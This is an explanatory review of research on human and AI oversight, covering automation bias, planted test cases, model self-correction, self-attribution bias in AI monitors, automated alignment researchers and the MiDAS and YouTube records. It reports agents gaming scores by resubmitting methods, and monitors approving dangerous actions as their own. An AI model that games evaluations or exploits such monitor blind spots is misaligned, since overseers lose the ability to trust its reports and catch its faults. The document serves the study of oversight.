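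The second study gave reviewers better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had done well in a trial version of the task, and paid them to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Participants recorded a first estimate, read the model's reasoned answer, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of points to look up, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. This group was small and recruited separately, but its results give no reason to think that the model's answers helped.

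After researching the model's answer, participants were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and participants who verified one may have taken it as support for the conclusion. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that the triage model read a patient's age and blood pressure correctly may trust its triage decision more, although neither fact was in dispute.

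The model's own checklist was a small example of a system helping to evaluate itself, and it failed. Experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

These studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. A newer model would probably get more of the questions right, so it would be harder for a reviewer to do better than accepting all of its answers.

### When a person and a machine do better together

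Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to hurt performance in tasks that required a decision and improve it in tasks that involved creating content. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

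This is a demanding comparison. The online workers in Recchia's first study improved by 16 points with the model's help, but they count as a failure here because the model alone would have done better. It is still a reasonable test for a hospital deciding whether to pay someone to check every triage decision, since the alternative is to let the model decide. It is less useful for deciding whether to keep someone on hand in case the model fails completely, because average performance on ordinary cases is weak evidence of performance in emergencies.

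The pattern makes sense if reviewers can improve on a machine only when they have knowledge that the machine lacks. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works well, but it depends on people knowing things the model has not learned, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

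A human reviewer's advantage over a model is likely to last longer if it comes from seeing different evidence than if it comes from general knowledge. A triage nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may never enter the record. An auditor who reads the record six months later has only what the model had, plus the eventual diagnosis if somebody recorded it.

### Green's objection and the reply

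Legal scholars and psychologists disagree about what these experiments imply for policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies legitimise faulty systems. If people cannot reliably find a system's faults, requiring them to check it leaves most of the faults in place. But the agency can tell its critics that a person reviews every decision, and may then adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended. On this view, an agency should have to show that its reviewers can find the system's faults before it counts their review as a safeguard.

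The objection is hard to dismiss because an organisation can easily report the wrong figure. A supplier might report 100% coverage, meaning that people reviewed every decision, without reporting the detection rate, which was often below one half in the experiments above.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a related weakness in Article 14. The provider, which designs the system, must make overseers aware of automation bias. But the causes also include motivation and the way an employer organises the work, which whoever uses the system largely controls. They add that the duty will be difficult to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on a machine, a regulator would have to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows.

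The reply to Green is that bad results come from badly designed oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) concede that oversight fails easily and can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. They argue that organisations should therefore treat oversight as a safety system, assign it to named people with suitable training and time, and judge it by whether it reduces harm. They also distinguish three aims for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. Vaccaro's meta-analysis counts against the third and most ambitious aim, but an organisation may need only the first two.

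*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that lists four conditions for an effective overseer. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to work, and want to do the job properly. In workshops held by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

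These lists of conditions are plausible, but they are not evidence that an organisation that meets them will catch more faults. That depends on how well the individual remedies work.

### Training, second reviewers and incentives

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. The monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students who were told they could check its instructions against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones. Those who were told they must check followed 3.31. A third group, who were taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes, followed 2.59. Only this last training made a reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

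None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the monitor misses a problem. To catch those misses, they have to keep watching everything themselves, which is the work the monitor was supposed to save them. This suggests that training might help hospital staff question the triage model's alerts but would do little for the patients it never flags.

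Pairs of students in the experiment did no better than students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, and people often make less effort when they share a task. Two reviewers who judge each case separately might do better.

Holding reviewers accountable or offering them money has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this was a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. In Recchia's first study, telling workers about a possible £6 bonus made no difference. The bonus was a rather remote reward, however, because it depended on whether the same model later scored better on other questions by imitating the workers' questioning.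 In the second study, one wave of participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose after they did their research. Payment can help people find rare targets, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but the frequency of the targets had a stronger influence.

### More time, and judging first

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence that the model is wrong. Twenty minutes of research per question, more than most review work allows, left participants more confident in the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues tried a different approach in their first study, where half the workers read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These workers moved less towards the model's own answer than the others did, and were more often right when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was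 73%, against 69% for the others, but the study did not establish that the arguments had raised it.

Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. All participants in both of Recchia's studies did this, but it did not prevent confirmation bias. Since nobody saw the machine's judgement first, the studies cannot show whether this order reduced the bias.

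A first judgement may be more valuable as an independent vote. The ten people who researched the questions unaided were right 73% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, a person and the model would agree on about 62% of the questions, and the answer they agreed on would be right 89% of the time. Someone could then look more closely at the other 38%. In practice their errors will overlap, so 89% is optimistic. Full independent judgements are also expensive unless an organisation gets them only for a sample of cases.

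Reviewers need authority to overrule the machine to correct its errors, as Ofqual's powerless advisory group illustrates, but that authority doesn't help them detect them. Participants in the flight and question-answering experiments were free to disregard the machine, but they did not recognise its errors.

### Planted test cases

Planting known faults among the ordinary cases has better experimental support than most remedies. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes, where one display in ten contained a T. Each student did this with and without 50 extra displays that came with feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the 250 ordinary ones. For the rest, they came in a single batch, and half contained a T. Both methods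 improved detection in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In a later version with 32 students and an eye tracker, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In another experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. The eye tracker showed that they did not examine more of the display but looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted cases, which may explain the result. A hospital that plants files with missed chest pain should therefore expect its reviewers to find more missed chest pain, but to overlook the confused 80-year-olds as easily as before.

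Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe and colleagues made to the search task, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Inserting test cases may still be cheaper, since a second person has to be paid to screen every image.

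Becker and colleagues also list several other changes that researchers have tried, with little success:

| Change to the search | Effect on misses of rare targets |
|---|---|
| An eye tracker shows people where they have not looked | No improvement |
| A camera records people as they search | Better detection overall, but rarity matters as much as before |
| Half the display appears at a time | No improvement |
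| People must wait before they answer | Rarity still increases misses |
| Two people search | Mixed results |
| People pick the item most like the target | The effect of rarity disappears, but every empty display produces something like a false alarm |
| People pick an item, then decide whether it is a target | The effect of rarity returns |

Airports already use planted cases. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

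Planted cases also provide a measured detection rate, which the earlier calculations lacked. But the rate depends on which faults someone chose to plant. A supplier that runs its own review team could plant obvious errors and truthfully report that its reviewers found nearly all of them. The figure would mean little unless an outside party chose the cases and kept them secret.

### From short tasks to professional auditors

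Most participants in these experiments were students or paid online workers with little knowledge of the subject and nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Professional auditors may well do better, because they have training, colleagues and a reputation to protect, and they can ask for more evidence when a file looks odd. The results for pilots, radiologists and security officers suggest that expertise does not eliminate the bias, but they don't show how large it would be in professional AI auditors.

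In other respects the experiments were easier than real work. The flight task took little more than an hour. In Recchia's studies, one answer in four was wrong and participants knew to expect errors, whereas a reviewer of a mature system may go weeks without seeing a serious error.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months following eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The team used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer had wanted to establish its quality first. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting, and a way to share findings gave the tutors a sense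 of community, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. The researchers did not measure how many faults the tutors missed. Still, people who never learn what became of their corrections may well become less careful. An hour-long laboratory experiment is too short to detect this, and fatigue and the gradual loss of clinical skill are also slow to appear.

The participants also had no financial reason to approve the system, so the experiments measure only what people miss without that incentive. An auditor whose client is the supplier may have it, and the experiments cannot show how often such an auditor would let a doubtful result pass.

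Finally, the experiments scored each case separately, while an audit can look for patterns across cases. An auditor who misses a third of the triage model's mistakes may still notice that most of the rest involve patients over 75, which could be enough to find the cause.

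## Experiments with models that check and correct themselves

Letting language models check their own work is appealing because they can read every file and every answer they write, while an auditor may read a few hundred files a year. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly on questions with known answers, so they can count both the errors a model corrects and the new ones it introduces.

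### Answer, critique, revision

Most of these experiments use some version of the same loop:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The same model, another model or a program criticises the answer.
3. The model receives the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.
4. The loop repeats until the critique finds nothing wrong or the rounds run out.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model answer, critique its answer and revise it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the revised answers scored about 20 points higher on average than the first ones. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, for example, its score rose from 15% to 45%. But its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critique of its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told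 the models which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points.

A critique helps if it adds something the first answer lacked. A model that rereads its own mathematical solution works from the same information as before, so it tends to accept the same steps. If a hospital's triage model marks a confused 80-year-old as "can wait", rereading the record will probably not change that rating, but a blood test result might.

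In some of the *Self-Refine* tasks, the new information may have been clearer instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the task of combining many concepts but spelled out the requirements in the first request. The first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Why revision can lower accuracy

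Huang and colleagues also asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions without any outside feedback. Accuracy fell for every model on both of the larger tests, which covered school mathematics and common sense. Some of the results were:

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
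| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests, but their programs used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Each question had five options and the model had two more tries after a wrong first answer, so guessing at random among the options it had not yet chosen would have brought its score to about 88%.

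Whether revision helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates two rates. The recovery rate *R* is the share of wrong first answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate *H* is the share of right first answers that it spoils. If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*

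Two of Zhang's results illustrate this. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 17% of its first answers right on school mathematics. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B got 89% of its first answers right on a reading test. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because there were far more right answers to spoil.

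Self-revision can more easily make a mature system worse, because the system has few errors to fix. The triage model sorts 95 patients in 100 correctly. If self-revision corrected 35% of the model's errors, it would still lower accuracy unless it changed fewer than about 1.8% of the correct decisions to wrong ones.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading test, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The models did not all follow the same revision procedure, so these counts are only a rough guide. In a separate comparison on the reading test, all five revision instructions lowered average accuracy across 11 models, and a neutrally worded one lowered it the least.

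One remedy is to revise only when the first answer shows signs of being wrong. Zhang trained a classifier, which he calls a gate, to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. But on the cause-and-effect questions, another model's gate blocked every useful change, so accuracy stayed at 56%, when revision every time would have raised it to 84%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because surviving records do not show that every gate was tested fully independently.

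### Tasks where checking is easier than answering

Self-correction works much better when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used a logic puzzle in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable to make a long formula true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check by substituting the values. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 35% to 65% after it revised its own answers, and a Gemini Pro model's rose from 97% to 100%. Across five models, revision changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

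The models received no outside information in this experiment, but they generated new information by substituting the values, a step they may have skipped the first time. On other reasoning tests and expert-level questions, where checking is harder, revision changed up to 13% of a model's answers from right to wrong. Revision still raised accuracy overall, although the strongest model gained the least.

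In specialised fields, checking an answer may take almost as much knowledge as producing it. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that when five models reviewed their answers to its materials science questions, they improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a mistake that did not exist. Triage is probably closer to materials science than to logic puzzles, because no quick calculation shows that a patient can safely wait.

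An outside check can give a model the information it lacks, but the model must be able to use it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could test, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models often returned to drafts they had already tried.

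The better models also improved drafts more, besides writing better first ones. When Llama 3.1 8B and another model started from the same draft with the same feedback, Llama finished 42 to 77 points ahead, even against a model with nearly twice as many parameters. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in a more practical task, in which models had a tool that reported whether the web links in their answers worked. GPT-5.1 ended with 0.6% dead links and the smaller GPT-5-nano with 7.5%, because GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

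These results show that the best models of 2026 can reliably correct simple, well-defined faults once a program has identified them, but not that the models can find faults nobody has written a test for.

### What reasoning models do when they reconsider

Huang's results are from 2023, and models have changed since then. Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and they often go back over that work with phrases such as "Wait". Many people took this to be built-in self-correction.

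In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied self-correction by finding each point in a model's working where it reached a possible answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematical problems from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the later reconsiderations did not change whether the answer was right, usually because they repeated it. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

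These figures leave out corrections that a model makes before its first answer, which may be more useful than later ones. Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions with varying amounts of reconsideration. More reconsideration in the training data improved the models' first answers by about 3.8 points, but increased the gain from reconsidering by only 0.3 points. Training on such text seems to make models reason better from the start, without making them much better at checking a finished answer.

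*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even less benefit. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its answers, it corrected five wrong ones, but only in their formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

A model's written working can also be a poor record of what it corrected. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted errors into the working of mathematical problems. Models of the R1 family still reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in the text. They corrected it in the text in less than 6% of cases. An auditor reading such text could report a fault in a correct answer, or credit the model with reasoning it did not use.

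### The self-correction blind spot

A model that fails to correct its own mistake may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge but not use it. Simply comparing how well a model judges its own errors and another model's cannot separate these explanations. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ successfully judged flawed reasoning in 44% of cases when another model had written it, but in only 17% when QwQ had written it itself. The gap looks like bias in its own favour, but part of it may arise because a model's own errors tend to occur on questions it finds difficult.

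Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removed this problem by using identical errors. He placed a wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is the share of its success that the model loses when the error appears as its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success with own error / success with user's error)

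For 14 models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models often corrected an error when it came from the user, but tended to continue from the same error when it seemed to be their own. Tsui traces this to training data, in which polished answers are common and visible corrections are rare. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,300 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot on school mathematics from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better on errors that seemed to be their own than on errors from the user.

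Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also inserted errors into models' working, but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found robust correction in a range of open-weight models, including some without special training in long reasoning. Both studies found that ordinary models have some ability to correct themselves, but they differ on how readily the models use it.

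An inserted error may also be easier to spot than a natural one, because the model might never have made it. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. This explains how reasoning models can do well on Tsui's main test but rarely correct a finished answer in Kang's study. Most errors that survive a model's own reasoning are ones it cannot yet recognise, at least without better evidence. Human reviewers in the earlier experiments were similarly limited, since practice on one kind of planted target did not help them find another.

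### Self-attribution bias

A deployed monitor often has to rate an action rather than repair it. Many software tools use a coding model to write a change to a program, then use the same model to judge whether the change is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's rating depends on where the change appears in the conversation.

The researchers compared three ways of having a model rate an action. In the first, a user message in a fresh conversation showed the model the action. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The researchers call it self-attribution bias when the model rates an action more favourably in either of the last two setups than in the first.

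Khullar and colleagues say they tested ten models, but their list has 11, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. The models rated code for correctness and security, and rated actions such as opening a suspicious email or sending a confidential document outside a company. Most ratings were on a scale from 0 to 10. All the models showed the bias, though not every model showed it in every setting.

Only the test of code correctness had an objective standard, because the researchers could run each change through the software project's own tests. They report these AUCs for GPT-5's code:

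| Where the code appears | GPT-5 rates its own code | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | – |
| The rater's earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked faulty code above sound code in about one of 100 pairs in a fresh conversation, but in eight when its code appeared in an earlier turn and 11 when it appeared in the same reply. The ratings of faulty code rose more than those of sound code, which is the worst pattern for a monitor because it makes the monitor more likely to miss the code it should flag.

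In one security test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a dangerous change when the bias was present. The most extreme reversals involved confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the bias. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation usually moved its rating by less than half a point, so the label alone does not create the bias. The wording of the request cannot explain it either, because in the coding tests the bias largely disappeared when the model rated another model's work in the same format. Giving a model more room to reason made no consistent difference, whereas Tsui found that reasoning models had almost no blind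 spot, which suggests that the two effects are related but not the same.

The right-hand column of the table shows why tests on fixed examples can overrate a monitor. Developers usually test a monitor on stored cases written by other models or people. On these cases, a monitor that rates code placed in its own earlier turn looks almost perfect. It performs worse only when the developer uses it to check actions it has just taken itself. A developer that chose its alarm threshold from the stored cases would then miss more faults than it expected, and the test results would not show the problem. Anyone who plants faulty cases to measure a self-monitoring system therefore needs to include faults that the system itself produced.

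Developers can reduce this problem fairly easily by copying the action and its context into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the text again. The tests used short, simple tasks, so they do not show how large the bias is in long working sessions. A new conversation also does not guarantee an AUC of 0.99 elsewhere. Tsui's models missed most of their natural errors even when these appeared to come from someone else.

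### Self-preference and errors that models share

Two other effects can also make a model too lenient, and people often confuse them with self-attribution bias.

*Self-preference* arises when a model chooses between texts. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to a preference for it. According to Khullar and colleagues, later research attributes the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Some models also favour text from related models. Self-preference is harder to interpret than self-attribution bias, because a strong model's own answer may in fact be better. Khullar and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping the action the same and changing only its place in the conversation.

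*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the concern that different models can also make the same mistakes, even when the monitor does not favour the model it checks. If the triage model and its monitor both learned from records in which few heart attacks appeared as confusion, the monitor may approve the triage model's mistake. Kohli's estimate that nine model judges amounted to about 2.2 independent votes implies an average correlation of nearly 0.4 between their errors.

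Having several copies of the same model discuss a question does not solve this. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematical problems, using nine responses per problem. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model reached 88.2%, perhaps because copies that read each other's answers no longer provide independent votes.

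Each of these effects needs a different remedy:

| Effect | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | A model rates an action too favourably when it appears as its own turn | A fresh conversation |
| Self-preference | A model favours text like its own | A judge from an unrelated family of models |
| Shared errors | Different models make the same mistake | Evidence that neither model had, such as a test result or a later diagnosis |

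A hospital that buys a second model from another supplier may therefore avoid the first two problems and still have the third.

### Automated researchers that retrain other models

None of the experiments described so far changed the models. A loop that does change a model also needs a step that finds a change that works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated this step for ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information.

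Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see what the others had tried, and they repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

Each failure had three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much the method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together before taking a root, so a zero on any test made the total zero. An agent therefore could not make up for failing one test by excelling at another. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

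The leading methods outperformed the original model on the hidden test for all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents could optimize for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, as we would expect from Goodhart's law. This suggests that using a variety of tests removed much of the need for an outside auditor.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

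Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, for two reasons. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try a method, look at its score and improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. The study shows that agents with rapid feedback can outperform people who have none, but not what the same people would achieve if they could run 150 experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

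The study used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to propose the methods, check the code before training and review suspected cheating afterwards. The model confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. Because the reviewer and the agents were the same model, the review may have missed kinds of cheating that the model doesn't recognise, so the true rate could be higher.

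In an early trial on a more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to guide its search, which makes the score weaker evidence that the correction worked. The triage loop could reach a measured gap of zero and still be wrong for the same reason.

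A few months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research nobody can score reliably is the more serious danger. Even without sabotage, they write, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both people and agents overlook, leading developers to trust an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, and their agents cannot improve anything without a test. A similar team of agents might well have retrained the hospital's triage model to recognise heart attacks in confused older patients, but only after somebody had noticed those patients and built a test from their records.

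## Records from public services, platforms and hospitals

In the laboratory studies, researchers could count a model's mistakes because they knew the right answers, but an organisation that runs an AI system rarely knows them. It usually has only a record of decisions that were re-examined and reversed, often because the person affected complained. The reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the number of decisions re-examined. It gives some idea of how often the system's flags were wrong, but doesn't measure how many faults the system missed. It also depends heavily on who asked for a review.

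### Fraud decisions in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud in claims for unemployment benefit. In some cases the program decided by itself that a claimant had committed fraud and imposed a penalty. In others it opened the case and then passed it to an investigator. The state later re-examined both groups and published these results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

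| Who made the decision | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The difference of 41 percentage points may reflect which cases the investigators received as well as what they contributed, since nothing suggests that the agency assigned cases at random. If investigators mostly received cases in which the claimant had answered the agency's letters, for example, they started with better evidence. The table may also understate their contribution, because it includes only cases that ended in a penalty and so omits any innocent claimants the investigators cleared.

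The agency wrote that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. A reversal therefore did not always mean that the computer had miscalculated. The program could find an overpayment by comparing records, but wage records are poor evidence of intent.

The investigators' cases also include a clear example of an error that people and software shared. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned about $460 in every week, including the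 weeks of the claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The other reversals amount to about 13% of all 14,454 cases. Investigators who followed the agency's averaging rule would have repeated the program's mistake however carefully they read the file.

Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier check, which had covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases when the Associated Press (2017) reported it. The 85% figure covers many more computer-only decisions and is the better estimate, although it leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed. The state was checking its own work in both reviews, but it had little reason to overcount its mistakes. Neither review measured how much fraud MiDAS missed.

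The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped computer-only fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. It later wrote this change into a court agreement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The review took another two years, and the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. Some claimants also sued and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

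### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules, and people to decide whether to remove many of them. In March 2020 it sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company then let the software remove more videos without review, accepting that some of them would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

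The next quarter was the first full one under the new arrangement. Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals in each quarter, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
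| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

The share of removals that users appealed stayed just under 3%, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, so reinstatements rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The true share of wrong removals was probably higher, because few people whose videos were removed appealed. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have wrongly removed more than five million videos. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but there isn't enough published data to narrow the range much.

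YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a user's account, for most videos that software removed without human review. This was fairer to users, but it gave them less reason to appeal a mistaken removal. The stable appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that mistakes stayed in proportion to removals.

The figures also do not isolate the effect of replacing people with software, because YouTube lowered its standard of evidence at the same time. In sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it chose to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer harmful videos. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the extra removals must have been correct, and some harmful videos came down sooner than a reviewer would have reached them. YouTube did not publish an estimate of either benefit, so outsiders can see some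 of the harm the decision caused but cannot weigh it against the benefits.

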